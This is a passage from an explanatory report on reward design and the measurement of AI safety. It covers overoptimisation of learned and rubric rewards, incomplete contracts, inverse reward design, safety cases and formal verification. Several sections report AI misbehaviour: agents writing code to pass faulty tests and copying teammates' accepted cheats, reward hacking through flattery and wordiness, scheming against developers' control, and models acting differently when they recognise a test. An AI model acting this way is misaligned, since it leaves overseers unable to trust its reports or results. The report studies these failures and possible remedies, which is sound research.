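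Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that such attempts can never fully succeed. If people could write down everything a language model does as readable rules, the result would be an expert system, a kind of rule-based program built in the 1980s. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that whatever makes language models better must be impossible to write as rules. But the weakness of the rules people have written by hand doesn't show that better ones are impossible. The failure with the stories is at least consistent with a milder claim, that overseers will often have to use models whose skill they cannot read as rules.

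Overseers can still check the skill by its results, as a hospital can check a nurse's hunches. Spangher and colleagues could do this because the votes and citations were already on record. But overseers cannot learn from a good score which cues a model relies on, so they may not foresee when it will stop working. The outcome may also be a poor proxy for what they care about. Citations measure attention, so a model could predict them perfectly partly by learning what is fashionable among academics.

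This check does not help when the important outcome has not happened yet. A model trained on German forestry records in 1850 would have learned that pure spruce grew very well, because the records did not yet show the second crop's poor growth.

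## What does the record suggest for designing rewards?

Anyone who designs a reward has to decide, before training begins, how many of their requirements to state. For example, a public library might want an AI system to fix a bug in the software that counts how many days late a book is. The software counts a book due on 28 February 2024 and returned on 1 March as one day late, but it was two days late because 2024 was a leap year. The library also has requirements that nobody there would think to mention, such as keeping the stored dates in their present format because another program reads them to send reminder letters.

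### Five ways to reward a bug fix

Programmed checks require developers to specify the most. A developer writes tests, each pairing an input with the exact answer the software should give. A computer runs every proposed fix against the tests and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Nobody looks at the code, so if a test's input is two dates and its answer is "2", a fix that simply prints "2" for those dates gets the same reward as one that handles leap years.

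With a rubric, the developer writes criteria in ordinary words and gives each a weight, such as 5 for handling leap years, 3 for explaining the cause and 2 for being easy to read. A second language model, the judge, marks which criteria a fix meets. The reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight, so a readable fix that handles leap years but explains nothing gets 7/10. The developer has to name each quality but can leave the definition of "readable" to the judge.

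Written principles apply to every task, so they contain even less detail about this one. A principle might be to avoid changes the user would object to. A judge can compare two fixes and reward the one that follows the principles better. The developer never has to mention dates, but the judge has to work out that the library would object to a new date format.

Developers can also learn the reward from people's preferences, though somebody still has to choose the people and the bugs. Programmers pick the better of two fixes, without having to say why, and a reward model learns to give every fix a score that would explain their choices. The usual formula puts the chance that a programmer prefers fix A to fix B at 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)/β)), where a and b are the scores and β reflects how erratic the programmers are. If β is 1, programmers choose A about 73 per cent of the time when it scores one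 point higher than B, and about 95 per cent of the time when it scores three points higher.

Under the last design, the system treats what the developer stated as evidence of what the developer wants. None of the library's tests involves a new date format, so passing them doesn't show whether a new format would be a problem for the library. A system that reasons this way leaves the format alone or asks.

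### Pushing a learned reward too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when developers optimise hard against a learned reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then selected answers that the small models scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked how the large model scored them. As optimisation increased, the large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose and then fell.

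They described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the system's answers have moved from where they started. The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scores highest. The gain in the gold score is then d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α were 1 and β were 0.1, the gain would peak at 2.5 when d is 5 and fall to zero when d is 10. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d). The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000.

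Bell-curve errors in the small model's scores would only make the improvement smaller than expected, so they don't explain the fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A penalty for moving too far from the original answers mostly had the same effect as stopping early.

Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in these systems, and Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted them too. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the decline. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the decline can begin before training has gone through the data once. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

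Gao and his colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of more data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the best achievable gain by only about 41 per cent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

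In both Gao's experiments and these, the "true" score came from another model. The experiments therefore show how a small reward model fails to copy a large one, but not how much of a programmer's judgement either model misses. Still, the library could not expect to solve its problem just by buying more comparisons.

### Rubrics under pressure

A rubric might seem safer because people can read what it rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions. They trained a small language model with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models from different companies check the judge's decisions against the same rubric.

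With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. All three panel members rejected 39 per cent of these new credits on medical questions at first and 65 per cent by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or crediting it for something it had only hinted at.

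The rubrics had a separate problem that a better judge did not solve. The researchers compared the medical model before and after they trained it using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged the answers without one. The next table shows the average change in the panel's scores after training, when it judged without the rubric.

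| Quality (scale of 1 to 7) | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting explains this. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9 per cent depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways an answer can go wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers that made more claims, including more false ones. A library that rewarded comments and explanations might likewise get a page of them above a fix that stops the reminder letters.

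This is the best recent evidence that people who rely on written criteria can repeat the foresters' mistake, though it has weaknesses. The judges without a rubric were also language models, and may all be biased towards short answers. The researchers ran training only once in each setting and did not test whether changing the rubric weights would fix the problem. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, where 76 per cent of the weight went to content.

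A second study found the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a stronger judge score their medical model every 20 steps on questions from outside its training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell to about 28 per cent, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. So the early training improved the answers, but the reward did not show when the improvement had stopped. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the tricks that such training encourages.

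### Cheats that spread between agents

Suppose one of the library's own tests is wrong and requires an answer of three days, so every correct fix fails. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems of this kind in 17 experiments totaling about 20,000 sessions. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

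Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

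Ninety-four per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheats helped only somewhat. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not).

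Behaviour differed greatly between models and also depended on the problem. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, saw a cheat accepted in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

These rates come from tasks that no honest agent could pass, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. They do show how strongly an acceptance rule can compete with a written instruction. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission, though the record also shows them how to cheat. The experiments involved no training, but Vaid cites several studies, including one Anthropic published in November 2025, as evidence that reward hacking learned in training on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. It is still unknown whether accepted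 cheats do lasting damage when they end up in training data.

### A reward as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that gaps in a reward are normal and mostly unavoidable. Economists reached the same conclusion about contracts long ago. The parties to a contract for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday for $200, don't intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the contract leaves out both exceptions. Nobody can foresee every exception, and writing down even the foreseeable ones would cost too much. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete reward would have to assign a value to every possible answer to every possible request.

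Incomplete contracts work because other institutions fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learns a path, and later somebody puts a vase of water in the way. The reward doesn't take vases into account, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk round it. If she knocked it over, a court might make her pay for it, her employer might sack her, other people might think less of her, and she would probably feel bad.

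Neither a rule about vases nor a general instruction to disturb as little as possible would be enough. If the boxes hold equipment for badly injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients, in which case they may care a great deal. The worker can usually tell whether the vase matters because she knows what her community would condemn. Harry Collins would call much of this collective tacit knowledge.

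The authors concluded that an AI system needs two abilities: to predict what people would condemn, and to count that against an action. In 2018 the first was the obvious obstacle. Language models have since learned a lot about human norms from text, and one could probably predict that a library would dislike losing its reminder letters. Vaid's agents didn't have to infer the norm because the rule was in their instructions, but many still broke it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. The reported audit seems to have acted a little like a court, though a weak one.

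The comparison with contracts is limited because a worker has savings and a reputation to lose, while an AI system has neither. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest subtracting from the reward whenever the system predicts that people would condemn an action. But that prediction is another proxy, and a system optimized hard enough may learn to take actions whose harm it fails to predict.

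Their paper also makes incompleteness look less like a failure. People sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later, and they agree to renegotiate or to let a third party decide. A developer can do the same by planning to revise the reward. This differs from overconfidence in calculability because the developer expects the first version to be wrong and has kept the ability to change it.

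### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tried to make a system allow for gaps in its reward by itself. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later meets lava, which she never considered.

The robot infers which true goals would have led Alice to write this reward for those maps. The inference relies on an assumption by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that designers tend to choose rewards that work well where they test them. They make the probability that Alice writes reward r when her true goal is g proportional to e^(βV). V is the value, by the standard of g, of what a robot following r would do on her test maps, and β measures how good a designer she is. Since no test map contains lava,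 goals that differ only in whether they forbid lava fit her reward equally well.

The robot then picks the route whose worst plausible outcome is best. Suppose that each step loses 1 point, a direct route through lava takes 4 steps and a detour takes 6. If lava might be worth −10, 0 or +5, the direct route could score −14, −4 or +1. The detour always scores −6, so the robot takes it. In the experiments, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that optimized the reward as written. This held even when nothing in their sensors was labelled as lava, because the lava's readings were unlike those of any ground that Alice had tested.

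The same reasoning would keep a robot away from an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers admit this and expected that robots would need to ask the designer questions, an approach that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) later developed. Other limits are harder to remove. The experiments used small grids with simple rewards, and the method works only if the robot considers something close to the true goal. It also needs a sensor that registers the difference, so a robot forester that could measure only trunks would have had no reason to be cautious about the soil.

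For a bug fix, nobody can list every goal a library might serve, but the cautious part of the idea carries over fairly easily. A system can check whether the tests ever covered the kind of change it is about to make and, if they did not, ask before proceeding.

### Rules or judgement

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours cultivating good values and judgement over giving a model clear rules. The company's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. Anthropic now thinks that a model needs to understand why people want it to behave in certain ways to cope with situations that nobody foresaw.

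Anthropic worries that a rule can affect a model's behaviour beyond the cases the rule fits badly. The constitution warns that a model that learns always to recommend professional help when somebody raises an emotional subject, even when this does the person no good, may come to see itself as the sort of system that cares more about covering itself than about helping. Anthropic grants that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

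OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on structure. It gives different levels of authority to instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users, and the higher level wins when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that people can. For example, the rules forbid helping any user with a bomb, but a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to mock them. OpenAI uses this approach to give users and developers as much freedom as safety allows.

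In practice, the two approaches overlap. OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and Anthropic also has prohibitions. Under either document, the model should comply if the library had said "don't change the date format", and would have to use its judgement if the library had said nothing. Both companies give arguments for their choices, but testing those arguments would require training otherwise identical models on each kind of document.

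Anthropic wants its constitution to be useful in training, and OpenAI trains its models to follow the *Model Spec*. Neither document is a reward, so a person or a model has to score how well an answer fits the text, and that score is still a proxy. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its released models did not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

Writing principles down also lets people criticize them. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the constitution adds transparency to a field where secrecy is normal, and even discloses that Anthropic's interests generally come before those of users. OpenAI likewise lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the *Model Spec*'s goals. A reward model trained on thousands of choices could contain the same priorities without anyone being able to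 identify them.

### The case for explicit rewards

This openness is a large part of the defence of explicit rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the weight went to content by reading the rubrics and adding it up, which nobody can do with a reward model.

Explicit rewards are also cheap. A computer can run the library's tests thousands of times for almost nothing, whereas programmers need time to compare two fixes. Automated judges also differ in cost, and the stronger one that Yang and colleagues used cost about 20 times as much per word as the one they trained with. Explicit rewards have also worked, and much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming came from training on answers that a computer could check.

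Human raters have faults too. They disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, and Goldberg's equations, which were fitted to clinicians' judgments, did better than most of those clinicians. Raters also like to hear that they are right. Vaid cites research showing that models trained on human preferences tend to agree with users' opinions. A programmer in a hurry may prefer a wrong fix with a confident explanation to a correct one with a hesitant explanation, whereas the explanation would not affect the result of a test.

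These are good reasons to use explicit rewards where the important things are easy to check, as with the number of days in February, but weaker reasons to rely on them for everything else. Spangher and colleagues found that hundreds of written criteria missed much of what readers liked in stories, though far less of what programmers looked for in code. So tests and a short rubric may cover most of what matters in a bug fix, but the rest still has to be checked some other way.

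### Whose preferences?

Learned preferences contain local knowledge only if the raters have it. Suppose the library doesn't charge late fees for days when it is closed. A contractor in another country who compares two code fixes has never heard of this practice, and will pick the tidier one even if it charges for those days. The librarian at the desk, whom nobody asked to compare the fixes, would notice the error at once.

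Varshney (2024), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, objects more broadly to how human feedback is collected. The people who give it often live in poor communities, and the work can be distressing. They apply standards chosen by the model's provider, which keeps most of the benefit. Varshney also objects to any provider that treats its own, usually Western, moral views as right for everyone. He wants models that communities can adapt themselves, and gives the example of Jacaranda Health, which adapted an open model for users in East Africa by training it further on Swahili text and questions about health and farming.

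The example supports Varshney's point about local knowledge, since people close to the users chose the material. It is less useful for moral disagreement, because a community can itself be divided, and whoever adapts the model has to pick a side. An open model also lets people remove safeguards that protect others.

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, doubts that anyone can infer values from behaviour. She repeats Scott's story of the dying German forest, which the forestry record only partly supports. Her example of Balinese cockfights, from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, is stronger. A man may bet a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that is plainly outmatched. A system that learned only from the bets would conclude that he is bad at gambling, when he is showing loyalty to his allies. It would be less likely to make this mistake if it also had kinship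 records or could ask him. So the example shows that a system needs context to interpret behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that values cannot be learned from behaviour.

Another difficulty is that most preference training aims at what people in general like, as Li, Min and colleagues (2026) point out in *TUX*. They asked 241 people, and language models playing 200 invented characters, to place ideas on scales, such as from stressful to thrilling for bungee jumping. People agreed only slightly more with characters whose personality and decision-making habits resembled their own than with random ones. A short profile evidently tells a model little about how a particular person sees things.

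### Changes that developers could make

Researchers have tested some remedies and only proposed others.

| Suggestion | Tested? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a stronger judge | Yes | More than halved the drop in overall quality in both of Mahmoud and colleagues' subject areas |
| Ignore a random part of the rubric at each step | Yes | Raised late scores by up to 7 points for Yang and colleagues, but did not stop the decline |
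| Let honest agents warn the others | Yes, with no training involved | One warning cut cheating from 61 to 12 agents in 80 for Vaid |
| Accept work only after hidden tests | Not in these experiments | Vaid recommends it |
| Give more weight to criteria against errors | Not in these experiments | Mahmoud and colleagues leave it to later work |
| Ask when the reward says nothing | Only for simple robots | Caution worked on small grids |
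| Reward measurable tasks less strongly | No | Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take it from economic theory |

Ignoring part of the rubric works because a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward every time. Yang and colleagues got the best results when they left out 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and each has an even chance of being left out, all three are left out together only one time in eight. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further.

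The timing of a warning matters. In Vaid's experiments, 20 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record already showed it as accepted. Hidden tests would help prevent cheats from being accepted. The library could hold back a test for 2028, which a fix written to fit the 2024 dates would fail. Agents also need a way to report that a test is wrong, and developers should avoid rewarding them less for reporting a faulty test than for passing it.

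Every developer can keep one score out of training and stop when it falls. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that is easier to obtain. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all their runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. But the method cannot reveal what the rubric omits, because it uses the same rubric.

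Finding those omissions requires someone who is free to judge the whole result. The library could ask the librarian to use the repaired software for a week and report anything that seems wrong, even if the tests and rubric don't cover it. If the reminder letters stop, the developer can add a test for them and train again. This approach combines the planned renegotiation of an incomplete contract with the local knowledge that distant raters lack. None of these studies has tested it on a reward.

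## How far can the safety of an AI system be measured?

A library can try out repaired software for a week and fix whatever problems the librarian notices. A chemical company that wants an AI system to control the cooling of a reactor needs to know beforehand how safe the system is, because mistakes could do much more harm. It could try to work this out in four ways.

It could set a pass mark, for example by simulating 1,000 faults and installing the system only if it handles at least 995. AI developers set similar thresholds for dangerous abilities, while some laws base theirs on the computing power used in training. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that Anthropic's AI Safety Levels separate models with early signs of dangerous abilities from models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Using a pass mark means assuming that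 the tests resemble real use and that the mark is in the right place.

The company could instead estimate the risk as a number. Engineers often use a fault tree, which breaks an accident into the failures that would have to happen together. Suppose the cooling pump fails once a year, and the AI system and a separate alarm each miss one pump failure in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, the reactor overheats once in a million years. But if a tenth of the AI system's misses come from a faulty sensor that the alarm also relies on, the reactor overheats about once in 10,000 years. The estimate therefore depends on whether anyone has noticed the shared sensor.

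The company could also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model tries to undermine its developers' control: training did not encourage such attempts, demanding tests found no tendency towards them, the model made none while the company used it internally, and people would have detected the reasoning behind any attempt.

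A safety case can include any kind of evidence, but it is only useful if somebody looks hard for its weak points. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

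Finally, the company could ask for a mathematical proof that the system will never let the reactor overheat, or that the chance of overheating is below a stated figure. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is illegal in the United States. But drug companies get their figures from trials on people, not from proofs.

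### What a good score can hide

Tests give weak evidence about rare disasters. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little optimistic, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without failing. At 95 per cent confidence, we can conclude only that the car fails less than about three times per million miles.

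By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that a driverless car has fewer than one per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for human drivers. Conditions would also have to stay the same, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them.

Even common failures can be hard to see in an average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers calculated that, if asked each of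 the four versions in a group four times, these models would get all 16 answers right 86 per cent of the time on average.

To see why the two figures differ so much, suppose a model always answers three versions correctly and gets the fourth right five times out of six. Its average for the group is 96 per cent. But four of its six answers to the fourth version, picked at random, will all be right only if the wrong answer is one of the two left out. That happens a third of the time, so the model scores 33 per cent for consistency on that group.

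People would not meet this harsh standard either. Human volunteers answered 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, so if their mistakes were unrelated, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so we can't tell from the results how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The results still show that a pass mark based on single tries can make two systems look more alike than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

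The models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although they came from three companies and made few mistakes on the other three versions. So a company that uses one model to check another can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail, just as the chemical company can't if its AI system and alarm share a sensor.

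Another problem is that models now often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the limits of testing only a finished model. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because training penalised bad behaviour in similar situations, or worse because nothing real seems to be at stake. In both cases, its score may not reflect how it usually behaves.

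Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar fault. Until 2015 they were sold with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same low figures. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

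### Proving that a system is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't rule out this kind of behaviour. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which would come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts.

| Part | For the reactor | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How temperature and pressure respond to each valve | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited |
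| Safety specification | Which temperatures are acceptable, and how small the risk of exceeding them must be | People's general impressions of whether the system is safe | Detailed formal rules covering all the important kinds of harm |
| Verifier | A check that the system meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

With a strong verifier, nobody would have to understand how the AI system works, because the proof could cover what the system does to the reactor. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

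The guarantee applies to the world model, which may be inaccurate. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the controller acts once a minute and the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong each time. After a week, or 10,080 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 36 per cent. The real probability may be much higher, since many errors would be harmless, but proving this would require knowing which ones.

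#### Where unstated knowledge comes in

Writing the specification also takes knowledge that people may not think to state. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells an example that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor had a rule to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. The engineers who wrote the rule meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant settings such as valve positions. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add more catalyst, the computer left the valve open and the reactor overheated.

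A verifier could have proved that this program followed the rule as the programmers understood it. The missing knowledge was easy to state, and one conversation would have supplied it. Shaw gives a harder example from a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. Experienced operators walking around the plant used to anticipate trouble from a new smell, a change in sound or a whiff of oil. They couldn't notice these signs from the control room, and a world model based only on the room's data would leave them out too.

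For a chatbot, the specification may have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, that people disagree about borderline cases, and that any simple proxy is subject to Goodhart's law. One of their suggestions is to write the specification in formal logic but let a trained neural network decide what counts as harm. The network could capture judgement that people can show in examples but can't put into words. But nobody could then read the most important part of the specification, so the network would need testing like any other model.

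#### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool ruled out certain bugs but could not rule out a defective transistor, let alone a failed landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounted for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

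Shaw describes how the security company CrowdStrike checked the wrong part of its software. In July 2024, the company sent out a faulty data file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It had validated its code in February and had sent out only data since then.

Dickson is even more sceptical about biology. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating the virus in a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

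A reader of Dickson's essay replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had also made a much narrower proposal, for a DNA-making machine that provably can't produce certain pathogens. This property is far easier to prove, but someone has to know which pathogens to exclude.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model that correctly predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can still be used in a proof. Engineers can also monitor the system and switch to a simpler backup controller when the readings depart from the model. They would then have to prove only, a couple of steps ahead at a time, that the AI system won't enter a state from which the backup can't recover.

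These are good answers for a reactor, but a model that allows for every possibility may leave no safe way to act. For example, if a car's world model allows for any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, the car is provably safe only when it is parked.

Hatfield-Dodds responded that advocates cite narrow, well-understood settings to argue that guarantees are feasible, but general-purpose AI to argue that they are necessary. He also thought monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee, but this objection is weak because a monitor could reveal that the world model is wrong. His complaint about narrow settings is harder to answer. Another commenter asked how anyone would model human psychology conservatively enough to prove that an AI system won't exploit it.

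#### The work in 2026

Research has since moved towards the narrow settings. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

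Ammann, by then the programme's director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 it had moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. He also thought countries had become less likely to agree soon to release powerful AI only with such checks in place. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where an earlier American military project had some success with formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

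AI has also made proofs much easier to find. Kelly and colleagues note that in 2026 OpenAI reported AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Dickson's doubts about whether AI would help in time therefore look weaker for the verifier than for the other two parts. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. The programme wants tools that help people express their goals and requirements, including those that rest on tacit knowledge, but no proof can show that people have included everything that matters.

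Shaw suggests a more modest kind of specification. For each property of a system, engineers would record a value, how much confidence it deserves and where it came from. The chemical company could then list a test result next to an operator's warning without having to combine them into one number.

### How nuclear power and aviation use numbers

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation already combine calculation with experience. Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually interpret as less than once in a billion hours of flight. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts.

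In 1975 an American study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 years in total, and at least five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in every 4,000 years of operation. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only American designs and because the three Fukushima meltdowns shared a cause, a tsunami that knocked out most of the backup power.

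Rasmussen's study was more useful for identifying the main sources of risk. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The same sequence had begun eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators worked out the problem in about 20 minutes, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. After the accident, the industry set up an institute to share such experience, and regulators made more use of numerical risk analysis.

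Airlines had made a similar mistake. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood their clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 NASA began to collect confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, who get some protection from penalties in return. These reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to put in a fault tree.

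AI developers lack much of the data that the nuclear and aviation industries use. Many similar pumps have run in nuclear plants for decades, and staff test them regularly. Engineers know how many pumps of a given type failed and how long they ran, so they can calculate how often that type fails. Investigators examine serious air accidents and usually publish what they find. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for 30 years, but AI developers often replace a model within months.

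AI companies have records of much of what their models do and can rerun a model after it fails. But they keep most of these records private and have no common definition of failure. Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million is therefore relying mostly on judgement.

### When inspectors disagree

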